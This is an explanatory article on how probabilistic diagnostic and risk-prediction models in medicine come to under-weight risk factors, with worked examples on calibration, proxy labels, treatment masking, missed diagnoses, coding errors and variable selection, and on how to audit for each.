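# Failure modes of probabilistic diagnostic AI in medicine and methods for auditing them

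## What a diagnostic probability means and when a risk factor is under-weighted

Probabilistic diagnostic AI uses information about a patient, such as a medical record, a scan or a typed account of symptoms, to estimate the probability that the patient has a particular disease. Clinicians use this probability to decide whether to order a test, start a treatment or send someone home. The models range from statistical formulas with ten inputs to neural networks that analyze images and language models that process text. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes diagnostic models, which estimate the chance that a person has a disease now, from prognostic models, which estimate the chance of developing one later. When a prognostic model predicts only a short way ahead, the distinction matters little when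 looking for errors, because both kinds of model produce probabilities and fail in the same ways.

A diagnostic model can predict the right number of cases across a whole hospital and still give patients with an important risk factor about half the probability they should get. A risk factor here is any characteristic or finding that raises the probability of the disease, whether or not it causes it. The usual summary figures can look excellent despite this error, and a clinician who trusts the model's probability may skip a scan that the patient needed. Auditing a model means comparing its probabilities with whether patients turned out to have the disease, group by group, both before and after the model goes into use.

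### Probability, odds and log-odds

A 3% probability of disease means that about three in every hundred patients given that probability should have the disease. A patient who has it may be one of those three, so a single case can't prove the probability wrong, and an audit has to work with groups.

Odds express the same information as a probability in a form that makes the arithmetic easier. They are the probability that the disease is present divided by the probability that it is absent, so a probability of 20% becomes odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability again.

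*Bayes at the Bedside* gives the rule for updating the odds of a disease after a new finding as post-test odds = pre-test odds × likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is how often the finding occurs in people with the disease, divided by how often it occurs in people without it. Habibzadeh (2025), in *Diagnostic tests performance indices*, applies this rule to an 80-year-old man with a raised level of PSA, a blood marker for prostate cancer. The test is positive in 72% of men with the cancer and 7% of men without it, so the likelihood ratio is about 10.3. Habibzadeh assumes a starting probability of 80%, or odds of 4.0. The positive result raises the odds to 41.2, a probability of 98%. If the starting probability had been 1%, the same result would have raised it only to about 9%.

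The starting probability of a disease depends heavily on where the patient is. *Ruling out pulmonary embolism across different healthcare settings* (Geersing, Takada and colleagues, 2022) pooled patient records from 23 studies of suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. The average rate of the disease was 7% in studies of people who came to an emergency department without a referral, and 24% among patients already in hospital or a nursing home.

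Taking the natural logarithm of the odds turns multiplication into addition. Log-odds are 0 at a probability of 50%, −2.94 at 5% and −1.73 at 15%. A logistic model, the standard tool of clinical prediction, is a sum on this scale:

log-odds of disease = intercept + (weight₁ × input₁) + (weight₂ × input₂) + …

The intercept is the log-odds when every input is zero. Each weight, or coefficient, is the amount the log-odds rise when its input rises by one unit. For a yes-or-no input such as cancer, raising *e* to the power of the weight gives an odds ratio, which is the odds for a patient with cancer divided by the odds for an otherwise identical patient without it. In *Diagnostic management of acute pulmonary embolism* (2023), van Es, Takada and colleagues built such a model from data on 28,305 patients. Its inputs include age, sex, earlier clots, recent surgery, cancer and the level of D-dimer,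 a blood marker of clot breakdown. An interaction term makes the weight of D-dimer vary with age.

A tree ensemble combines the outputs of many branching rules, and a neural network passes its inputs through layers of weighted sums, so neither has a single readable weight for each risk factor. A language model generates a probability the same way it generates any other text, so the number may not come from a formula fitted to patients with that disease.

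### From a probability to a scan

A probability changes a patient's care only through an action threshold, the value at or above which clinicians test, treat or get an alert. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* traces the idea to Pauker and colleagues, who in 1980 described a test threshold, below which the disease is too unlikely to justify a test, and a treatment threshold, above which a doctor can treat without further testing.

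The right threshold depends on the consequences of acting and not acting, which *The threshold model revisited* compares using expected utilities. Let *B* be the benefit of acting on a patient who has the disease, *H* the harm of acting on one who doesn't, and *p* the probability of disease. Acting is worthwhile on average when *p* × *B* exceeds (1 − *p*) × *H*, so the threshold is at odds of *H*/*B*. A threshold of 5% corresponds to odds of 1 to 19. Van Calster and colleagues explain that choosing this threshold means accepting up to 19 false positives for each true positive.

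The harms of a lung CT scan include radiation, reactions to the contrast dye and the discovery of small clots that might never have mattered. Clinicians weigh such harms differently. Discussions with clinicians in several countries produced thresholds from 5% to 40% for ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant.

This arithmetic assumes that about 5% of the patients given a 5% prediction have the disease. If 10% of them have it, a hospital that set its threshold at 5% is in effect applying a 10% threshold to those patients, though no one chose it.

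### Good ranking and correct numbers

Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients with the disease above those without it. The usual measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the same as the c-statistic for a yes-or-no outcome. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease has a higher prediction than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. The AUROC depends only on the order of the predictions. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, although even a woman at extremely high risk of cancer would then fall below the threshold for advanced surgery.

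Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed rates. Its simplest measure is the observed-to-expected ratio, the number of cases found in a group divided by the sum of the model's probabilities for that group. A ratio above 1 means that the predictions were too low. Among 894 women with ovarian tumours, ADNEX ranked risk very well, with an AUROC of 0.91, but its observed-to-expected ratio was 1.23, meaning there were 23% more malignant tumours than it predicted. The ratio is easy to read backwards. Van Es and colleagues describe a value above 1 as overestimation in their methods, and *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine* contains the same error.

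Two models can rank patients almost equally well and lead to very different care. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, compare QRISK2 and NICE Framingham, which both predict ten-year cardiovascular risk, using a validation study of 2 million British patients. The AUROCs were 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham, but NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At a threshold of 20%, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while the well-calibrated QRISK2 would have selected 110. A model's predicted risks can also become less accurate over time while its ranking holds steady. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, report that this happened with EuroSCORE, which predicts death after heart surgery. Between 2001 and 2011, observed mortality in Britain and Ireland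 fell from 4.1% to 2.8% and the average prediction rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, while the AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85.

Calibration comes in degrees, and the 2019 article by Van Calster and colleagues lists four:

- **Mean calibration:** the average prediction equals the overall disease rate.
- **Weak calibration:** in addition, the predictions are neither too spread out nor too bunched together. The measure of this is the calibration slope, which should be 1; a value below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme.
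- **Moderate calibration:** among patients given 10%, about 10% have the disease, and likewise at every other level.
- **Strong calibration:** predictions match observed rates for every possible combination of inputs. The article calls this goal "utopic".

A moderately calibrated model can still fall well short of strong calibration. As an extreme example, *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) describes a predictor that assigns everyone the population average, which is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling patients apart. The same paper gives a more realistic example in which a disease model is calibrated over the general population but not for patients with a certain medical history, who are too few to affect the overall error much. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced the term multicalibration for the stricter requirement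 that calibration hold in many groups at once.

Pulmonary embolism provides a real example of a low average risk that hides patients at much higher risk. Doctors often rule out the disease using a clinical checklist, the Wells score, and a D-dimer test. When van Es and colleagues applied their model to patwhom one such procedure had cleared, the average probability was 2.2%, close to the 2% that the field accepts as safe. Yet 44% of those patients had individual probabilities of 2% or more, and about 4% had probabilities above 10%. The 44% is probably too high, because the model overestimated risk by up to a percentage point in this range, but an error of that size can't account for the patients above 10%.

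### An invented emergency department

In a hypothetical example, doctors in an emergency department suspect pulmonary embolism in 10,000 patients. A model estimates each patient's probability of having one, and everyone at or above 5% gets a CT scan. Assume that the reference standard (the test, follow-up or expert review that determines who had the disease) catches every embolism, including those in patients who had no scan.

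| | Patients | Embolisms found | Observed rate | Average prediction | Embolisms expected | Observed-to-expected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active cancer | 1,000 | 150 | 15% | 8% | 80 | 1.88 |
| No active cancer | 9,000 | 450 | 5% | 5.78% | 520 | 0.87 |
| All patients | 10,000 | 600 | 6% | 6% | 600 | 1.00 |

The model predicts the correct total number of embolisms. It predicts 70 too few among cancer patients and 70 too many among the 9,000 other patients, which raises their probabilities by an average of less than one percentage point.

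Odds ratios measure how far the model under-weights cancer. The observed odds are 0.15/0.85 with cancer and 0.05/0.95 without it, a ratio of 3.35. The same calculation on the model's average predictions gives 1.42. On the log scale these ratios are 1.21 and 0.35, so the model gives cancer about 29% of the weight it should. If cancer were the only input to a logistic model, the correct formula would have an intercept of −2.94 and a cancer weight of 1.21. The faulty one would have a weight of 0.35 and a slightly higher intercept, −2.79, which keeps the predicted total correct. In a model with more inputs, both odds ratios also include the effects of whatever tends to accompany cancer, such as greater age, so they are a fair first comparison but neither has to equal the coefficient inside the model.

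Of the 150 cancer patients who have an embolism, 60 score below 5% and get no scan. A correctly weighted model would also score some of them below 5%, since a few patients with cancer have nothing else that points to a clot. But if the model underestimates the log-odds by about the same amount for every cancer patient, one who scores 5% has a real probability of nearly 10%, so the department's effective threshold for scanning cancer patients is about twice the intended one.

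The AUROC is a poor way to detect an under-weighted risk factor. The 600 patients with an embolism and the 9,400 without one form 5.64 million pairs, and in 70% of those pairs both patients have cancer or neither does. Raising every cancer patient's log-odds by the same amount would not change the order within any of these pairs. In the remaining pairs, the correction would help when the patient with cancer has the embolism and hurt when the other patient has it, so part of the gain would cancel out.

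The cancer rate in the example is realistic. Among the 12,612 emergency patients without a referral whose records Geersing and colleagues pooled, 1,013 had active cancer. Of those, 153 (15.1%) had an embolism, compared with 6.7% of the patients without active cancer. The real odds ratio is therefore about 2.5, lower than the example's invented 3.35.

### Under-weighting, exactly

A model under-weights a risk factor when it gives patients who have the factor lower probabilities than their observed disease rate warrants, after taking account of everything else it has about them. In symbols, for patients with the factor and a prediction of *p*:

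P(disease | prediction = *p*, factor present) > *p*

Suppose that 800 of the department's patients all get a prediction of 8%. Of the 100 with cancer, 15 have an embolism, and of the 700 without cancer, 49 do. That is 64 cases among 800 patients, exactly 8%, so moderate calibration holds and a calibration plot (observed rates drawn against predicted ones) would show perfect agreement at this prediction. But the rate is 15% with cancer and 7% without. Each patient's 8% already reflects age, D-dimer and the other inputs, so unless the model has mishandled one of those as well, the gap is attributable to cancer.

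The comparison needs to include patients without the factor. If the model's probabilities were too low for them to the same degree, the fault would be general, not specific to cancer. Small groups can also show gaps by chance, so a statistical test is needed to rule that out.

The definition doesn't refer to the model's internals. The size of the cancer coefficient alone can't show whether cancer is under-weighted, because other inputs may carry the same information. Suppose a logistic model has a weight of 0.41 for active cancer and 0.80 for current chemotherapy. For a cancer patient on chemotherapy, the two weights add up to 1.21. A patient with untreated cancer gets only 0.41, and whether that is too little depends on the observed rate among such patients.

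Collinearity, or strong correlation between a model's inputs, makes coefficients unreliable to interpret but doesn't threaten predictive performance, according to the guide *Developing clinical prediction models*. In the simulations of *Performance of binary prediction models in high-correlation low-dimensional settings*, the choice of fitting method hardly affected how well the models predicted. However, methods that drop inputs automatically were less consistent in which ones they kept when the inputs were highly correlated. A factor may therefore be absent from a finished model only because the method happened to keep a near-duplicate instead.

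A risk score can reflect a factor that is not one of its inputs. CHARGE-AF, which estimates the risk of atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm), does not use sex as an input. Yet in *Prediction performance and fairness heterogeneity in cardiovascular risk models*, Kartoun, Khurshid and colleagues (2022) found that it classed women aged 65 to 74 as high risk far less often than men of the same age, by 33 percentage points in their largest dataset. Height is a likely reason. It is one of the score's inputs, as *Genetics of height and risk of atrial fibrillation* notes, and *A Discussion of the Contemporary Prediction Models for Atrial Fibrillation* cites a study in which men's greater height entirely explained their higher risk. These findings do not show that the gap between men and women is the right size.

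Including a risk factor in a model also does not guarantee good calibration across that factor's values. CHARGE-AF includes age, but in the same dataset its calibration slope fell from 1.22 among people aged 45 to 54 to 0.42 among those aged 85 to 90. In the oldest group, the predicted differences in risk between patients were much too large.

Sometimes omitting a risk factor goes with wrong predictions, and the errors can differ in direction between groups. The American Heart Association's PREVENT equations estimate cardiovascular risk without using race. Yan, Bacong and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations*, checked them in 361,778 primary care patients in California. They fitted a line to observed and predicted risk, where a slope above 1 means more disease than predicted. For total cardiovascular disease, the slope was 1.18 in White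 patients, 1.16 in Black patients, 1.02 in Hispanic patients and 0.84 in Asian patients. Within the Asian group, it was 0.99 for patients of Indian origin and 0.73 for those of Chinese origin.

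## Why a risk model gives a factor too little weight

A fitting procedure picks the weights that best reproduce the outcomes in its training records. If those records misstate who was ill, who had the risk factor or how patients would have fared without treatment, the procedure can give the factor too little weight even when it works perfectly. Some of these faults are also present in the records an auditor would use to check the model, so the check misses the error. Language models, which learn from text instead of a table of patients, have their own causes of error.

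### Labels that stand in for the disease

Developers often have no direct record of who was ill, so they train the model to predict a proxy label, which is recorded data that stands in for the disease, such as costs or billing codes. If patients with a risk factor have lower costs or fewer billing codes than other patients who are equally ill, their scores will be too low, even if the model predicts the proxy accurately.

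*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) traced this fault in a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm ranked patients by their expected need for care rather than diagnosing them, but the mechanism is the same. Its inputs came from the previous year's insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, drugs and costs, but not race. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified for the program automatically, and doctors considered enrolling others above the 55th. The developer trained the algorithm to predict each patient's total medical costs, on the reasonable assumption that sicker people cost more.

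The researchers had the scores and health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one academic hospital. At the 97th percentile of risk score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, worse control of diabetes and more severe anemia than White patients with the same score. Yet the algorithm was well calibrated for costs. In the top 5% of scores, later care cost $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. The algorithm could predict costs well and still underestimate how sick Black patients were because their care cost $1,801 a year less than that of White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Poorer access to care and lower trust in doctors may explain this gap, but the researchers could not separate the two with their data.

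To estimate the effect on enrollment, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the cutoff were equally ill. The Black share of patients who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The size of that increase depends on using the number of chronic conditions to measure need.

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models in the same way, changing only the label. For each one they looked at the patients in the top 3% of scores:

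| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The three models perform similarly on the usual measures of prediction, but the Black share of the highest-risk group nearly doubles from the first to the last. The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the original analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Using a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, while keeping the same inputs and training process, reduced that excess by 84%, to 7,758.

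An auditor who checks such a model against its training label will find nothing wrong. To detect the fault, the auditor has to compare the model's predictions with a measure of illness that was not used in training, such as laboratory results or a doctor's review of the charts.

### Treatment that hides a risk

In the mid-1990s, a large American project compared ways of predicting death from pneumonia, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. One method produced readable rules, including one that asthma lowers the risk of dying. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, explain that the pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general.

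Suppose that without intensive care, 20% of pneumonia patients with asthma would die, compared with 10% of the others. The odds ratio is 2.25, a weight of 0.81 on the log-odds scale. Now suppose that intensive care cuts the death rate in the asthma group to 8%. The death rates in the training records are then 8% and 10%, so the odds ratio is 0.78 and a logistic model gives asthma a weight of −0.25. If a hospital then sends home everyone with a predicted risk below 9%, the patients with asthma lose the treatment that made their risk low, and 200 of every 1,000 die instead of 80.

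A doctor reading the weights would probably notice a negative one for asthma, but partial masking is harder to spot. If only half of the asthma patients had gone to intensive care, their recorded death rate would have been 14% and the weight would have been 0.38, which has the right sign but is less than half the right size.

The project's neural networks were its most accurate models, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression. The team still chose logistic regression. Both kinds of model had learned the asthma pattern, but in logistic regression anyone could see the weight and change it. The team could have corrected the neural network's handling of asthma too, but they worried that it had learned other patterns nobody knew to look for.

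That worry had some basis. Caruana and colleagues later fitted a newer kind of readable model to 14,199 patients from the project, of whom 1,542 had died. It again assigned lower risk to patients with asthma, and did the same for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect that patients in these last two groups, too, may seek care earlier and get more aggressive treatment, but they call for further investigation before anyone edits those two terms. The model's readability did not reduce its accuracy here, as its AUROC was 0.86, compared with 0.85 for the random forest and 0.84 for logistic regression.

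Whether the asthma weight is an error depends on what the model is for. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) calls the unrepaired model good for health insurers, who want to know what will happen to patients under the usual care. It becomes dangerous when someone uses it to decide on that care. In *The Risks of Risk Assessment*, Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2025) call such predictions risks "under current care" and find the same problem in QRISK3. British doctors use QRISK3 when deciding whether to prescribe statins to lower cholesterol. Its developers ignored statins that patients started during follow-up, so some patients may have a low predicted risk because similar people in the data later took the drug.

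Adding treatment as an input does not solve this. The New Zealand PREDICT model includes a yes-or-no input for blood pressure drugs. For a 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes them, with a systolic pressure of 120, it gives a five-year cardiovascular risk of 15%. Changing only the drug input to "no" lowers the figure to 11%. Van Geloven and colleagues attribute the difference to factors missing from the model, such as an earlier diagnosis of hypertension, that both lead doctors to prescribe the drugs and raise the risk. Training only on people who don't take the drugs would also give her about 11%, because those people are healthier to begin with.

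A factor can also look protective because the model includes its consequences. An analysis of more than 17 million British adults linked smoking to fewer COVID-19 deaths after adjusting for respiratory disease and other factors. Smoking causes respiratory disease, so the weight on that disease captured some of smoking's harm. The researchers warned against a causal reading, yet France nearly left smokers out of its shielding policies. For prediction alone, a small or negative smoking weight may be correct in a model that also includes respiratory disease.

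Ordinary validation can't expose masking by treatment, because the patients in the test data were treated the same way as those in the training data. A prediction of 8% for pneumonia patients with asthma therefore matches the observed rate. The auditor has to ask which patients were treated, how intensively, and whether the model will change that. Models that estimate whether a disease is present now are less exposed because later treatment can't alter the answer, although treatment given before the diagnosis can still affect them. If many cancer patients in an emergency department already take blood thinners, a model for diagnosing blood clots will underestimate how much cancer raises the risk for a patient who takes none.

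### Disease that nobody looked for

The reference standard in the invented emergency department detected every embolism, but real records contain only the disease that someone found. If a patient with a small clot goes home without a scan and never comes back, the training data will list that patient as having no embolism.

Selective testing lowers the weight of a risk factor when doctors miss more disease among patients with that factor. For example, they might attribute a cancer patient's breathlessness to the tumour and not test for an embolism. Suppose 150 of 1,000 cancer patients and 450 of 9,000 other patients had an embolism, and doctors found 60% of the cases in the first group and 90% in the second. The training data would then contain 90 cases among the cancer patients and 405 among the others, which lowers the odds ratio from its true value of 3.35 to 2.10. A model fitted to these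 data would predict a 9% risk for cancer patients when the true figure is 15%. A check against the same hospital's records would miss the error, because the observed-to-expected ratio would be exactly 1. If the two detection rates were reversed, the odds ratio would be 5.05 and the model would give cancer too much weight.

A model in use can cause this fault when its scores determine who gets scanned. In the invented department, of the 150 cancer patients who have an embolism, 60 score below 5% and get no scan. If the hospital counts only the clots it sees on scans, it records 90 cases, against the 80 the model predicted. The observed-to-expected ratio then appears to be 1.13, when it is really 1.88. Retraining on those records would preserve most of the error.

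McCarthy, in *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*, a presentation from the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), reports that VA sites identify only about one in three suicides among the veterans in their care, so the VA also uses death certificates. A model trained only on the site reports would have counted about two-thirds of the veterans who died by suicide as survivors or as deaths from other causes. If the sites missed the same share in every group, the predicted probabilities would be about a third of what they should be, but the odds ratios would hardly change, because suicide is rare. The weights would be wrong if the sites missed a larger share of suicides in some groups than in others.

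Selective testing affects inputs too. Blood urea nitrogen is a test that can point to kidney damage or heart failure. In the pneumonia data, most patients had a value of zero for it, which meant that nobody ran the test or that someone assumed the result was normal. The model predicted a lower risk for these patients, which suggests that doctors had skipped the test in people who looked well. An input like this reflects the doctor's suspicion as well as the patient's chemistry, so the model also lowers the predicted risk of a patient who missed the test because the night was busy.

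An auditor can start by comparing how often doctors scanned patients with and without the risk factor at similar predicted probabilities, and how often those scans were positive. A lower scan rate and a higher share of positive scans in one group suggest that doctors are missing disease in that group. This isn't proof, because doctors choose whom to scan partly based on information missing from the record. Following up patients who weren't scanned gives stronger evidence.

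### Errors in recording a risk factor

Random errors in an input usually pull its weight towards zero. For a continuous input such as heart rate, let *X* be the patient's true value, and let the record contain *X* plus an error *U* that is unrelated to *X*, to the disease and to the other inputs. The fitted weight is then roughly

fitted weight ≈ true weight × Var(*X*) / (Var(*X*) + Var(*U*))

where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. The formula is exact for ordinary linear regression and a good approximation for a logistic model when the effect is modest. Suppose that true heart rates in a department have a standard deviation of 18 beats per minute and a single reading has an error with a standard deviation of 12. The fraction is 324/(324 + 144), or 0.69, so a true weight of 0.020 per beat becomes about 0.014. Statisticians call this attenuation or regression dilution.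 More patients do not cure it. They only make the estimate of the wrong number more precise.

A factor loses more weight when other inputs correlate with its true value. Var(*X*) in the formula then becomes the part of the variance that those inputs can't explain. If age, temperature and the other inputs explain half the variance, the fraction falls to 162/(162 + 144), or 0.53. Some of the lost weight moves to those inputs, which partly corrects the prediction for patients whose temperature rises with their heart rate. The model still underestimates the risk for patients whose only warning sign is their heart rate.

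For a yes-or-no factor the effect can be worked out by counting. Suppose that the invented department's records contain a cancer code for 60% of the patients who have active cancer, and also, wrongly, for 5% of those who don't. Suppose too that coding errors are equally likely whether or not the patient has an embolism. On average, the records would look like this:

| Cancer code in the record | Patients | Patients who really have cancer | Embolisms | Embolism rate |
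|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1,050 | 600 | 112.5 | 10.7% |
| No | 8,950 | 400 | 487.5 | 5.4% |

The odds ratio between the two rows is 2.08, while the true one is 3.35. On the log scale, the code gets about 61% of the weight that cancer should have. Wrong codes lower the odds ratio more than missing ones do. Leaving out 40% of the cancers would by itself lower it only to 3.08, while wrongly coding 5% of the other patients would by itself lower it to 2.57, because that 5% amounts to 450 people, or 43% of everyone with a code.

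The model underestimates risk most for the 400 cancer patients without a cancer code. It scores them as if they had no cancer, at 5.4%, although 15% have an embolism. It therefore predicts about 22 cases among them, when there are 60. Among all 1,000 cancer patients it predicts 86 cases instead of 150, close to the 80 that the department's faulty model predicted. Ordinary coding errors could therefore produce nearly all of the under-weighting in that example.

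An auditor who groups patients by the same cancer code will miss the problem, because the model predicts a 10.7% risk of embolism for patients with the code and 10.7% of them have one. To find the gap, the auditor needs another source that identifies who has cancer, such as a cancer registry or a careful reading of a sample of charts. A recorded cancer rate that is implausible for the hospital is a reason to investigate.

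Raising the weight by hand would be a poor fix. The odds ratio of 2.08 is correct for this unreliable code, and increasing it would raise the predictions for the 450 people who have the code but not cancer, while doing nothing for the 400 whose cancer is missing from the record. The weight becomes too low if the model moves to a hospital with accurate coding, where every patient with the code has cancer and the model still predicts a 10.7% risk for them.

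The odds ratio depends on the assumption that coding errors are equally likely in patients with and without an embolism. If coders had caught 90% of the cancers in patients with an embolism and 55% in the rest, still with 5% wrong codes, the odds ratio would have been 3.38. That would look almost correct, even though many cancer patients would still have no code.

### A risk factor that matters mostly to a minority

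Developers often start with hundreds of candidate inputs and let a procedure choose among them. A common method, the lasso, picks the weights that minimize

prediction error + *k* × (sum of the absolute sizes of the weights)

where *k* sets how heavily the method penalizes large weights. An input keeps a weight above zero only if it reduces the total error enough to pay for its penalty. The total runs over all patients, so a factor that matters a great deal to a small group may reduce it very little.

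REACH VET, the model the VA uses to find veterans at high risk of suicide, became the subject of a public dispute over whether it gave a risk factor too little weight. Each month the system scans health records, picks out the 0.1% of patients with the highest predicted risk and alerts staff, who review their care and contact them. An early version had 381 variables. Ronald Kessler of Harvard reduced them to 61, and says in Government Executive's *Inside VA's yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk* that accuracy rises as variables are added, then levels off and eventually falls. McCarthy describes the method in his slides as an elastic net, which combines the lasso's penalty with a penalty on squared weights, and gives correlated measures as one reason for using it.

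Military sexual trauma, the VA's term for sexual assault or harassment during service, was not among the model's 61 variables. The Fuller Project's *Artificial Intelligence* revealed this in 2024, and also that the model gave extra weight to being "divorced and male" or "widowed and male" but to no group of women. Matthew Miller, who directs suicide prevention at the VA, said the agency had considered military sexual trauma but left it out because other variables were stronger predictors of suicide. Male veterans do have a higher suicide rate than female veterans, so a positive weight for being male is not in itself an error.

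Even if Miller's reason is true of the whole population, it can be a bad reason for leaving military sexual trauma out for women. Kimerling, Makin-Byrd and colleagues, in *Military sexual trauma and suicide mortality*, followed about 6 million male and 361,000 female VA patients whom staff had screened for such trauma. Among the men, 1.1% reported it, and their hazard ratio for suicide was 1.69, meaning that they died by suicide at 1.69 times the rate of other men. Among the women, 21.2% reported it, and their hazard ratio was 2.27. Taken at face value, these figures imply that the excess risk among people reporting trauma accounts for about 21% of suicides in women and less than 1% in men. Women made up under 6% of the patients, so a procedure that minimizes the total error would mainly reflect the men's figure.

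The difference is larger for suicide attempts. I.M. Matters' *Military sexual trauma linked with later suicide attempts* (2025) summarizes a study of just over 5 million VA patients aged 50 or older. By age 90, an estimated 8.7% of women who had reported military sexual trauma had attempted suicide, compared with 2.9% of other women. For men, the figures were 18.7% and 6.3%. Nearly all of the difference was in nonfatal attempts. The difference in fatal attempts was 0.27 percentage points for men and 0.15 for women.

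REACH VET's other inputs may have carried much of the same information, so none of this proves that it gave survivors scores that were too low. The model includes depression, bipolar disorder, recent suicide attempts and certain prescriptions. *State of the Knowledge of VA Military Sexual Trauma Research* reports that military sexual trauma makes women veterans nine times as likely to develop post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and raises the odds of any mental health diagnosis. Related diagnoses can account for all of a factor's apparent effect. *Association Between Positive Results on the Primary Care–Posttraumatic Stress Disorder Screen* notes that studies generally link PTSD to more suicide when they ignore other mental health conditions, and to less when they adjust for them.

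There is also fairly good evidence that other factors do not fully absorb the trauma's effect. Kimerling and colleagues still found a raised suicide risk after adjusting for psychiatric conditions, age, rural residence and physical illness. The study of older veterans found that the trauma raised the risk of an attempt whether or not the patient had a PTSD diagnosis, and HealthDay (2025) quotes its researchers describing those without one as "a high-risk population". But neither study adjusted for everything in REACH VET, which also tracks visits and prescriptions. The direct test is to compare the number of suicides among veterans who have reported trauma with the number the model predicted, separately for men and women. The VA told Government Executive (*VA is updating its AI suicide risk model to reach more women*, 2024) that it had tested the model for fairness across "key demographic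 populations", but a model could pass that test while underestimating risk among the women who report trauma. The VA declined to give the Fuller Project any data on the veterans it had flagged.

Under-reporting may also have made the factor look weaker before selection began. Naomi Mathis of the advocacy group Disabled American Veterans raised this objection while the VA was preparing its update. *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025) reports that one in three women tell their VA provider about military sexual trauma, while anonymous surveys suggest that more than two in three may have experienced it. If so, at least half of the women whose records show no trauma have experienced it, and comparing them with the women who reported it understates the effect of trauma, unless the two groups differ in other ways.

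The VA began using REACH VET 2.0 in June 2025. The new version adds military sexual trauma and intimate partner violence as predictors and removes race and ethnicity. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients*, its developers used data on more than 7 million veterans from 2016 to 2019, 650 predictors and ensemble methods, which combine the outputs of several models. They report better identification of cases and equitable performance across demographic groups. Because the data, method and inputs changed together, the improvement can't be credited to the two new factors.

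Refitting a model on a group it predicted poorly can help more than adding a missing variable. *Retraining the veterans health administration's REACH VET suicide risk prediction model* examined veterans involved in the legal system, who have one of the highest suicide rates among VA patients. Refitting the model on those veterans alone improved predictions more than adding predictors related to their legal involvement. The share of flagged patients who later attempted suicide or died by it rose by 0.7 percentage points, and the share of cases missed fell by almost two points. Predictions improved for attempts but not for deaths. The result suggests that part of the problem was weights fitted to the majority, though the refitted model correctly identified only five more patients a month on average.

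Even if the model had weighted trauma perfectly, the program would still have missed most suicides. *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET* found that the original model missed 98.1% of them. It missed so many largely because it flagged only one patient in a thousand.

### Faults between the record and the model

A model with correct weights can still receive incorrect inputs. The cardiovascular risk model QRISK2 was available as an online calculator and inside SystmOne, a records system for British general practices made by the company TPP. For years, the two versions could give different risk estimates for the same patient.

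QRISK2 used diagnoses coded in Read 2, but SystmOne used a different coding system, CTV3, so its built-in calculator needed a table to translate between them. *QRisk2 in TPP "fixed" but up to 270,000 patients affected* (Digital Health, 2016) reports TPP's statement that some clinical codes were missing from the tool before TPP integrated it, and that translation mistakes added further errors. When such a table has no entry for a diagnosis, the calculator treats the patient as not having it. The published weight for that diagnosis is still correct, but the calculator multiplies it by zero. The opposite mistake gives a patient a diagnosis that nobody made, and the UK medicines regulator, the MHRA (2016), confirmed that scores could be too high as well as too low.

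TPP identified the errors in April 2016. Geddes warned the affected practices in a letter from NHS England, *In full*, that scores going back to 2009 might be inaccurate. The calculator went wrong when it filled in its fields from the patient's record, or when a practice used it to search its records for high-risk patients. If a doctor cleared the fields and typed in the details by hand, the calculator did not use the translation table and the score was correct. The online version did not use the table either, so it was unaffected.

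TPP disabled the calculator during the investigation and had fixed it by 9 June. It estimated that 260,000 to 270,000 patients were affected, or about 100 in each of 2,600 practices. Most of the changes in score were small, and the MHRA judged the overall risk to be low. The error mattered most for patients whose corrected score crossed a treatment threshold. NHS England asked practices to start with patients not taking statins whose score had risen from below 20% to 20% or more, then move on to those not taking statins whose score had risen from below 10% to between 10% and 20%.

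People already taking statins whose new score was below 10% were harder to advise. The drug had lowered their cholesterol, which is one of the inputs, so the corrected calculator could not show what their risk would have been without treatment. The letter recommended that doctors explain this plainly and let patients choose between continuing the drug and a trial without it.

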